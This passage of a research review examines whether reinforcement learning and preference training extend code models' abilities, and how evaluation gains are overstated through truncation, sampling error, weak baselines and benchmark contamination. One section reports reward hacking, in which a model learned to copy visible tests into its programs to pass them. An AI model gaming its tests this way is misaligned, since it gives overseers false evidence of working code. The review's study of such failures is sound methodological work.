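These counts are too small to show that training narrowed the model's range. If gains and losses were equally likely, five changes would split four to one or five to zero, in either direction, 37.5% of the time. Some changes may also be due to sampling luck, since a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem fails all 128 attempts about 28% of the time. But the list provides no evidence that reinforcement learning made many new problems solvable.

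The mathematics results are more detailed. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on another 821 from the same set and on MATH500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
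| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and little of the loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. A developer who wants to do well on both measures could stop training early.

The narrowing also depended on the training method. Yue and colleagues compared models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms. Their pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three slightly exceeded the starting model's 69.1. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight improved pass@k at large $k$, though not enough to match the starting model.

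The trained model does worse partly because its answers are less varied. When the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, it did slightly better over many attempts but still did worse than the starting model. They also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model, and found them similar to the starting model's most likely answers. That check used only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

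By contrast, a 7B model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its starting model at every number of attempts, again in mathematics. This is consistent with the idea that outside data can supply solutions that a model's own samples lack.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as solvable. Yue and colleagues use the starting model's pass@256 as a proxy for the most that training could achieve. They acknowledge that even random text would contain a solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. If a model writes a correct program once in a million attempts, it can solve the problem in principle, but a developer who samples 128 programs will almost never see that solution.

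### Problems the starting model never solved

The clearest counterexample in code comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They built problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of colored tape, and the factory can remove a color from the front or add one to the end. They invented a text-based programming language for these factories, so models couldn't have seen solutions in it during earlier training.

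The study concentrated on one family of problems, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The family had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each (pass@128). After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 100%.

The reward made the difference:

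- With a reward only for passing every test, training stalled, because all the attempts failed.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
- With the share of tests passed as a warm-up, followed by the pass-or-fail reward, the model stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. It then improved suddenly and went on to solve nearly every problem.

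Researchers call such a sudden jump after a long plateau grokking. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the plateau alone took about 346,000 attempts. A developer who drew a single batch of 128 samples per problem from the starting model would probably have found no correct program to use in a preference pair. On-policy sampling worked here because the model changed during training and eventually began to write correct programs.

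The starting model may have had an extremely small chance of solving these problems, but plain pass-or-fail training couldn't make use of it. If the researchers drew 128 programs for each of the 100 test problems, all 12,800 failed. Assuming the same pass rate on every problem, that rate could still have been about 0.02%. At that rate, about one in six batches of 768 attempts would contain a passing program.

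The result is also narrower than 100 solved problems might suggest. They all require the same kind of pattern detector, so a model that discovers one general method can solve the whole family. The model had many chances to find that method because it trained on hundreds of similar problems. In the mixed collections that Yue and colleagues studied, a given difficult idea may appear in only a few problems.

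The same warm-up failed on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose a little but the rate of fully correct programs stayed at zero. Training on easier problems could replace the warm-up, but only some kinds worked. The model went on to master the target family after practice on another pattern-matching family, but not after practice on a family of similar difficulty that treats the colors as binary digits.

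Sun and colleagues also tried saving correct answers and adding up to three of them to later groups for the same problem. The sudden improvement came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level than with fresh samples alone. They suggest the model took longer because the saved answers were off-policy. They didn't test that explanation separately, but the result fits the idea that saved answers help most while new correct ones are scarce.

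In another experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Training covered separate skills, such as handling a moving container or gravity. On problems that combined two skills, the trained model passed 60 to 70% of the time, up from almost never before training. It still failed nearly every time on special cases where the paths repeat perfectly, which called for a different approach.

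These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach models to solve some problems they previously couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts. They don't refute the finding that ordinary pass-or-fail training on mixed problems mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Both studies used reinforcement learning, so neither shows what training on preference pairs would have done.

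### A gain in pass@32 without tests or a teacher

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student writes. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, found that a student can improve just as much without the teacher. They began with mathematics, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student. A 4B teacher's scores were wrong for 30.6% of final answers, penalising correct ones or favouring incorrect ones, and a 235B teacher's were wrong for 50.6%. Yet students trained only on the wrongly scored answers improved about as much as the others.

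The researchers then removed the teacher. They took the 20% of tokens to which the student had given the lowest probabilities, and gave each the same negative score. This worked about as well as the teacher's scores, whereas a fixed positive score made training collapse. Their final method, On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA), varies the penalty:

$$
A_i=-\frac12-\frac{H_i-H_{\min}}{2\,(H_{\max}-H_{\min})}
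$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy at token $i$, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies among the selected tokens in the same answer. The penalty is −0.5 where the model was most certain and −1 where it was least certain. Penalising an unlikely token moves probability to the alternatives, mostly to the likelier ones.

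For the code experiment, Ding and Zhang trained the model on problems from the contest site Codeforces. The model wrote one answer per problem, and training used no tests, correct solutions or preference pairs. OPSA can therefore use problems that the model never solves. The researchers did use tests in a small way, choosing which checkpoint to keep by its MBPP+ score.

They then drew 32 programs for each benchmark problem. "Average" is the share of all programs that passed:

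| Model and benchmark | Average, before | Average, after | pass@32, before | pass@32, after | More problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 25.71 | 37.57 | 37.14 | 52.00 | 26 of 175 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval+ | 78.75 | 85.79 | 93.90 | 97.56 | 6 of 164 |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench v6 | 24.14 | 32.09 | 49.14 | 55.43 | 11 of 175 |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, HumanEval+ | 81.52 | 83.62 | 96.95 | 98.17 | 2 of 164 |

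On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B gained 11.86 points in average accuracy and 14.86 in pass@32, solving a net 26 more problems at least once in 32 attempts. Training did more than make known solutions more frequent, since that alone would have raised the average much more than pass@32.

But the training gave no information about which programs were correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned new algorithms. It could probably have solved many of these problems already by working through them differently. If so, its original pass@32 understated its ability, which is a reason to doubt that a starting model's pass@k is an upper limit on what training can draw out.

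The mathematics results suggest how this happened. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Ding and Zhang switched it off for training and for most tests. OPSA seems to have brought much of that behaviour back. Qwen3-4B's answers to one set of competition problems grew from about 8,000 tokens to 21,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers also tested thinking mode, on 90 problems from three competitions:

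| Qwen3-1.7B | Average | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, before OPSA | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| Thinking off, after OPSA | 35.8 | 65.6 |
| Thinking on, before OPSA | 35.2 | 71.1 |
| Thinking on, after OPSA | 40.7 | 72.2 |

Turning on thinking mode, without any training, raised pass@32 more than OPSA did. With thinking already on, OPSA added only one solved problem out of 90. Ding and Zhang caution that the method may not substantially extend what a model can discover. They don't report thinking-mode results for code, so the LiveCodeBench gain might also shrink with thinking on.

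Results from training on mathematics alone support this reading. That training raised Qwen3-4B's average on LiveCodeBench by only 2.2 points, but it raised pass@32 from 37.1 to 45.7, which is 15 more problems solved. More than half of the gain in pass@32 was therefore possible without training on code.

GRPO, which does use correct answers, also raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@32 on the competition problems with thinking off, from 31.1 to 54.4. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that the starting model overtakes the trained one at larger numbers of attempts, because a model can gain at 32 attempts and still lose at 256. Their models also had no thinking mode to switch off.

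### Preference pairs and repeated attempts

Preference training could also narrow a model's range. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, tried to prevent this in models that repair software projects. They changed the DPO and KTO objectives to reward variety, which gives a different ideal policy:

$$
\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma/\zeta}\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\zeta\big)
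$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the trained model is tied to the reference model, and $\zeta$ is $\gamma$ plus the weight on variety. In ordinary DPO, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are equal, so two correct solutions keep their original proportions. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.10 and $\zeta$ to 0.11. If one correct solution starts out 100 times as likely as another, the new objective reduces that ratio to about 66.

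By this formula, ordinary DPO wouldn't make one correct solution crowd out another. But real training stops before it reaches the ideal policy, and a common solution receives more updates than a rare one because it appears in more pairs. This may explain the loss of variety that Yu and colleagues observed.

They labelled whole repair attempts by whether the final code passed its tests, then trained on pairs. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, these were the results on SWE-bench Verified:

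| Training | One attempt | One chosen from 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | not reported |
| SFT | 43.8 | shown only in a graph |
| SFT, then modified KTO | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| SFT, then modified DPO | 49.8 | 57.7 |

For the last column, a selection system picked one of the 16 attempts, and the problem counted as solved only if that attempt was correct, so pass@16 would be at least as high. The modified DPO also beat a version without the variety term, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. This suggests that preference training can preserve more of the variety in a model's attempts, but some of the gain could come from the selector having better candidates.

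The experiment doesn't compare sources, because its preference data combined attempts by the trained model and by a stronger teacher, GLM-4.5. The studies that did swap sources (*PLUM*, Step-KTOder, and Miao and colleagues' exchange of data) compared pass rates without testing many attempts at hard problems. Wu, Anand and colleagues measured pass@10 after training on human-written solutions, but did not train the model on its own programs.

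The nearest comparison is Xu and colleagues' work on CodeContests, which used 1,000 samples per problem. But DPO on human solutions and iterative DPO both did far worse there than the model before DPO, and iterative DPO also used some human solutions.

The direct experiment would train two copies of a model on preference pairs for the same hard problems, one copy on its own programs and the other on another model's. A model's own samples supply no pairs for problems it never solves, so the researchers would need to report results on those problems separately. A difference in pass@k on them would mainly reflect having a correct program to learn from, whereas a difference on problems where both sources supply pairs would reflect the source of the programs.

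## How a gain can be overstated

A training method can appear to improve a code model because of the way researchers measured the result. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, describes a case that a second check exposed before publication. Sadasivan trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 1,085 examples from larger models, hoping to teach it habits such as checking its own work. Its HumanEval score rose from 14.6% to 29.9%, but the test had cut off every answer at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the score fell from 36.0% before training to 28.0% after it. In solved problems, out of 164:

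| Output limit | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 24 | 49 | +25 |
| 1,024 tokens | 59 | 46 | −13 |

An answer that reaches the length limit before its code is complete fails the tests, even if the program would have been correct. Doubling the limit added 35 solved problems for the untrained model and none for the trained one, so the shorter limit had mainly lowered the untrained model's score. This result doesn't fit Sadasivan's explanation that the trained model wrote long passages of reasoning and ran out of room, because the trained model should then have gained from the higher limit.

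The training here was imitation of other models' text, with no on-policy run for comparison, so the case can't show which source of programs is better. But the same measurement mistake could distort a comparison of sources. If one source writes shorter programs, a student trained on them may finish more often under a tight limit.

### Unfinished and unreadable answers

Truncation affects larger models too. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from changes in how often the models finished their answers. On the problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at the lower limit, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting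 models reached 80% on the same problems.

A tight limit on answer length can also hide a gain. After one model in the study learned to write longer answers, the share it finished within about 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the limit used in training.

A finished answer can still count as wrong if the scoring software can't find it. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) attributed 82% of the reinforcement learning gain on general knowledge and science questions to answer format in four pairs of models. For a pair of larger models, the share was 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Code evaluations similarly use software to extract the program from the surrounding text, so researchers should count unfinished and unreadable answers separately from wrong programs.

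### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the problems that its makers could have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger set. If a model solves a proportion $p$ of $n$ problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$
\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

A score's standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary if the researchers drew new problems and new answers. It is 3.1 points for a score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems, and 2.7 points for a score of 12% on the 148 problems of BigCodeBench Hard. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the first score is compatible with a true rate between 74% and 86%, and the second with one between 7% and 17%.

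The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If two models each score around 80% on HumanEval and we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. The gap would have to be almost 9 points, or about 14 problems, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In Miao and colleagues' 2024 swap, the leads on HumanEval were two and three problems.

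By the same calculation, the 8-point fall in Sadasivan's experiment has a standard error of about 5 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the original gain was false than that training did harm.

### Comparing models problem by problem

Treating the two results as independent wastes information, because both models attempted the same problems. An easy problem raises both scores and a hard one lowers both, so much of the luck in the choice of problems cancels when we compare the models on each problem. A paired comparison makes use of this. With one answer per problem, it takes three steps:

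1. Record whether each model passed each problem.
2. Set aside the problems on which both passed or both failed. Count those that only the first model solved, $b$, and those that only the second solved, $c$.
3. Calculate how often $b+c$ coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ to $c$. If neither model is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one.

The standard error of the difference is

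$$
\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}
$$

Suppose one model solves 131 HumanEval problems and another solves 137. That gap of 3.7 points can be strong or weak evidence:

| Solved only by the first model | Solved only by the second model | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.5 points | 3% |
| 4 | 10 | 2.3 points | 18% |
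| 20 | 26 | 4.1 points | 46% |

A paper that prints only total scores doesn't let readers tell these cases apart. Most of the source comparisons in code print only totals.

Sampling several answers per problem lets a comparison detect smaller differences between models. Researchers average each model's passes on each problem, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error of these differences across the problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, for a model that scores about 50% on HumanEval, the smallest statistically significant difference is 11 points without pairing the two models' results by problem and 8 points with pairing. Pairing and averaging together reduce it to between 2 and 4 points.

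Always taking the most probable next token makes the answers repeatable, but it doesn't reduce the variance of the score as resampling does. In Miller's simplified example, a model has a different chance of success on each true-or-false question, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without randomness, the model always passes the questions where its chance was above one half and always fails the rest. This triples the variance between questions, which resampling can't reduce.

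Miller also calculates that an evaluation needs 969 problems to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. Miller assumes that researchers have averaged away the randomness in the answers, that difficulty is evenly spread and that the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but these assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 problems. With HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest difference that researchers could detect 80% of the time would be about 6 points.

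Results on the same problem aren't independent, whether they come from overlapping benchmarks or repeated answers. Researchers can account for this by treating those results as one cluster when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for paired and clustered calculations.

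Wang warns that variation between random seeds can't replace a standard error across problems. If three training runs with different seeds give similar scores on one benchmark, the training is stable, but all three models were tested on the same problems.

### Testing again on the problems a model failed

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems. On a single try it will fail about 70 of them. If it tries those 70 again, it will solve about 21, even with no training in between. A researcher who trained the model between the two tries could mistake the 21 for problems it had learned to solve.

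Conversely, looking only at the problems a model solved the first time makes it seem to forget. It will fail about 21 of those 30 problems on the second try, even though the total it solves stays at about 30.

Requiring more failures reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight attempts in a row 43% of the time. An evaluation can correct for this by choosing the hard problems with one set of samples, then drawing fresh samples from both the starting model and the trained one. If the trained model solves 25 of the 70 failed problems and the starting model solves 21 on its second try, training added about four.

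Yang used this method for the problems picked at the tight limits, choosing them with four samples and scoring the models on four others. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its starting model had failed eight times. Only about five of these (3.5%) held up after more sampling or a reading of the answers. Subtracting the number of problems that only the starting model solved corrects the gain further, because luck produces these too.

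### Weak baselines

A gain also looks larger if the model or method it is measured against scored lower than it should have. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the score reported for the model before reinforcement learning was well below its official score or its score in standardised tests. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly.

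Software faults can also make a gain look larger than it is. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that mix a model's own answers with a stronger model's during training. Several papers had reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But a fault in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had weakened the SFT runs. The library split each batch into parts to save memory, and under certain settings it used the gradient from only the first part. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the fault did not affect them.

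Another program had a smaller fault in how it averaged the loss. Correcting both faults raised the SFT score on a set of mostly mathematical benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, averaged over three runs. With the corrected SFT, the usual sequence scored 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method.

Poor tuning of the SFT baseline inflated the gain almost as much. One of the mixed-method papers had trained its baseline with a tenth of the learning rate used in the others. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 when they repeated that run and 53.8 when they used the other papers' settings, which cut the mixed method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

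These experiments used mathematics, but the faults were in general training software, so code studies that relied on it could have the same problem. Poor tuning can also distort a comparison of sources. Training on another model's programs may require a lower learning rate than training on the student's own. If so, using the same rate for both, chosen to suit the student's programs, would make the other model's programs look worse.

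### The best checkpoint and the best benchmark

Researchers save many checkpoints during training and often report the one with the highest score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. The starting model is tested only once, so its score isn't inflated in this way. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on separate validation problems.

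Choosing which benchmark to emphasize after seeing the results can also overstate a gain. With seven independent benchmarks and no real difference between two models, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 30%. Researchers should therefore name their main benchmark before they see the results, and report the others whatever they show.

Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash to write C++ programs and tested it on 26 tasks. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, they report that the share solved before any test feedback rose from 1.9% to 45.2%. They are unusually open about choices that may have inflated this gain. The 45.2% comes from four trials selected as the best, and six of the 26 tasks were also in the training set. The trained model's prompts included information about interfaces and compilation that the researchers had taken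 from the tests, while the starting model got the original prompts.

Selecting trials probably contributed little, because an earlier checkpoint scored 43.3% without it. Changing the prompts could matter far more, but its effect is unknown without a run of the starting model on the new prompts. The result is also very imprecise because there were only 26 tasks, and the 95% interval for the final score runs from 31% to 60%.

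### Evaluation tests that accept wrong programs

Tests used for evaluation miss mistakes, just as training tests do. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, whose tests are more thorough. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Other samples give lower rates. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a rate of 6.5% for 101 LiveCodeBench examples, and found that LeetCode rejected four of 216 debugging patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

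In a sample of 300 training problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reduced the share of incorrect programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11% by generating more tests. But Ma and colleagues show that the benefit of adding tests levels off when the tests resemble each other, because an incorrect program that passes one is likely to pass the next. In their approximation, $n$ tests with an average correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent tests. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a mistake and $\rho$ is 0.1, ten tests catch about 69% of incorrect programs, a hundred catch 87%, and no number of tests catches more than about 89%.

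Weak tests raise scores, but they don't necessarily exaggerate the difference between two models. If a model truly solves a share $t$ of the problems and the tests accept a share $f$ of its wrong programs, its measured score is $t+f(1-t)$. With $f$ at 10%, a true rise from 30% to 40% appears as a rise from 37% to 46%, which slightly understates the gain. Weak tests can overstate a gain if training raises $f$. If $f$ rises from 10% to 20% while the true rate stays at 30%, the measured score rises from 37% to 44%.

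### Programs fitted to the training tests

Training rewards whatever passes, so it can raise $f$ in this way. In an extreme case from *The Weakest Link* (2026), the prompts for a 0.5-billion-parameter model included the tests its program had to pass. After GRPO, the model scored 92.0% on MBPP by copying the tests into its code, but 1.8% by a stricter measure of success.

Less obvious cases are common in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 software repairs from the training data for the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation described in the problem report.

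The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so such errors don't average out like random noise. Their effect on the trained model can still be small. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained one group of models with MBPP's few tests as the reward and another with the additional tests from MBPP+, using five random seeds for each. It then scored both groups on new problems with the stricter kind of tests. The group trained with stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

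These results differ partly because copying visible tests works on every problem, whereas a mistake rewarded because of a gap in one problem's tests may be useless on others. Scoring the trained model on new problems, with tests not used in training, guards against overstating the gain in either case.

### Benchmark problems in the training data

A model that has seen a benchmark's problems and solutions can repeat them from memory. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models (models without instruction training) for this. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test problem, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other problems from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. A problem counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full description and reference solution, apart from differences in spacing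 and capitalization.

| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ERNIE copied a spelling mistake from one problem's description. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems, so its much lower leakage figures don't make it a clean substitute. A model that has memorized the original solution word for word wouldn't be counted as leaking if the HumanEval+ reference solution is written differently.

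When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked problem as wrong, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. The 3.7% is a lower limit on ERNIE's ability, since it could probably solve many of these easy problems without having seen them. The low figures in the table may understate how many problems a model remembers, because it can remember a problem without reproducing it in this test.

Changing familiar problems is another way to check whether a gain is overstated. On 89 software tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% when the requirements or starting code changed, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the new versions were harder.

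None of these models was a student in the experiments that swapped the source of the training programs. There, both copies of the student start with the same memorised solutions, so contamination would raise both scores and leave fewer problems on which they could differ. Contamination could favour the other model's programs if that model had memorised benchmark solutions and repeated them in the programs it wrote for training. Removing training problems that resemble the benchmark, and testing on problems published after both models' training data was collected, would reduce this risk.

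### Designing a fair comparison of sources

A fair experiment would train copies of one student model on preference pairs that differ only in which model wrote the programs. The chosen and rejected programs can each come from the student or from another model, which gives four combinations. Comparing two runs that differ only in the source of the chosen programs isolates the effect of that source, and the same works for the rejected programs. The swaps in 2024 and 2026 changed both sources at once, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

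In the two mixed combinations, one program in each pair comes from the student, so the student can lower its loss by learning to recognise who wrote each program, as it can with Xu and colleagues' pairs of human solutions and model failures. A fifth run could draw half its pairs from each mixed combination, so that authorship no longer predicts the label.

All the runs need to match in other respects:

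| Hold fixed | How to do it |
|---|---|
| Problems and difficulty | Keep only problems for which both models wrote a passing and a failing program |
| Tests | Label all programs with the same tests, and use different, stricter ones for evaluation |
| Number of pairs | Take the same number from each source for every problem |
| Program length | Choose programs of similar length, and check how often each trained model finishes |
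| Compute | Allow the same number of training tokens and updates, and try the same learning rates in every run |

Keeping only the problems that both models solve requires more samples from the weaker model. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 128 samples will include at least one passing program about 92% of the time. The compute needed to write and test programs differs between sources, so researchers should report it separately from the compute used for training.

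A matched experiment would show whether authorship itself matters, but matching also removes a stronger model's real advantage on problems that the student never solves. A second experiment could show which source is more useful in practice by letting each contribute whatever it can within the same total budget.

Each combination needs several training runs. Nechnech and colleagues' repeated KTO runs had a standard deviation of about 1.6 LiveCodeBench problems. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.3 problems, and averaging five runs on each side reduces it to about 1.0. These figures cover only the variation from training, so the researchers would still need a paired comparison across problems.

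Another control is to train two sets of models on separate batches of the student's own programs. Any difference between the two sets must be due to chance, so a difference between sources has to be larger than that to suggest a real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. The paper also cites research that found the standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small.

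For evaluation, the researchers would draw many fresh programs per problem, say 32 or more, from the starting model and every trained model. The same samples would give the average pass rate and pass@k. Results should also be separate for problems at different distances from the training data. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) does this for a model that repairs software, with these scores for a single attempt:

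| Problems | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 37.4 | 45.7 | 8.3 |
| New, from software projects seen in training | 36.7 | 44.4 | 7.7 |
| New, from other projects | 32.2 | 40.0 | 7.8 |
| A separate benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 15.7 | 20.2 | 4.5 |

The gain was almost as large on new problems as on those in the training set, so memorised solutions can't explain most of it.

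Finally, researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter. The study of weak training tests set this margin at 1.5 points, and its results fell within the margin, which supports the conclusion that any average effect was small. A lack of statistical significance alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the experiment may have had too few problems to detect a larger effect. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a 2-point difference between sources would take about 1,600 problems, roughly ten times as many as HumanEval has.
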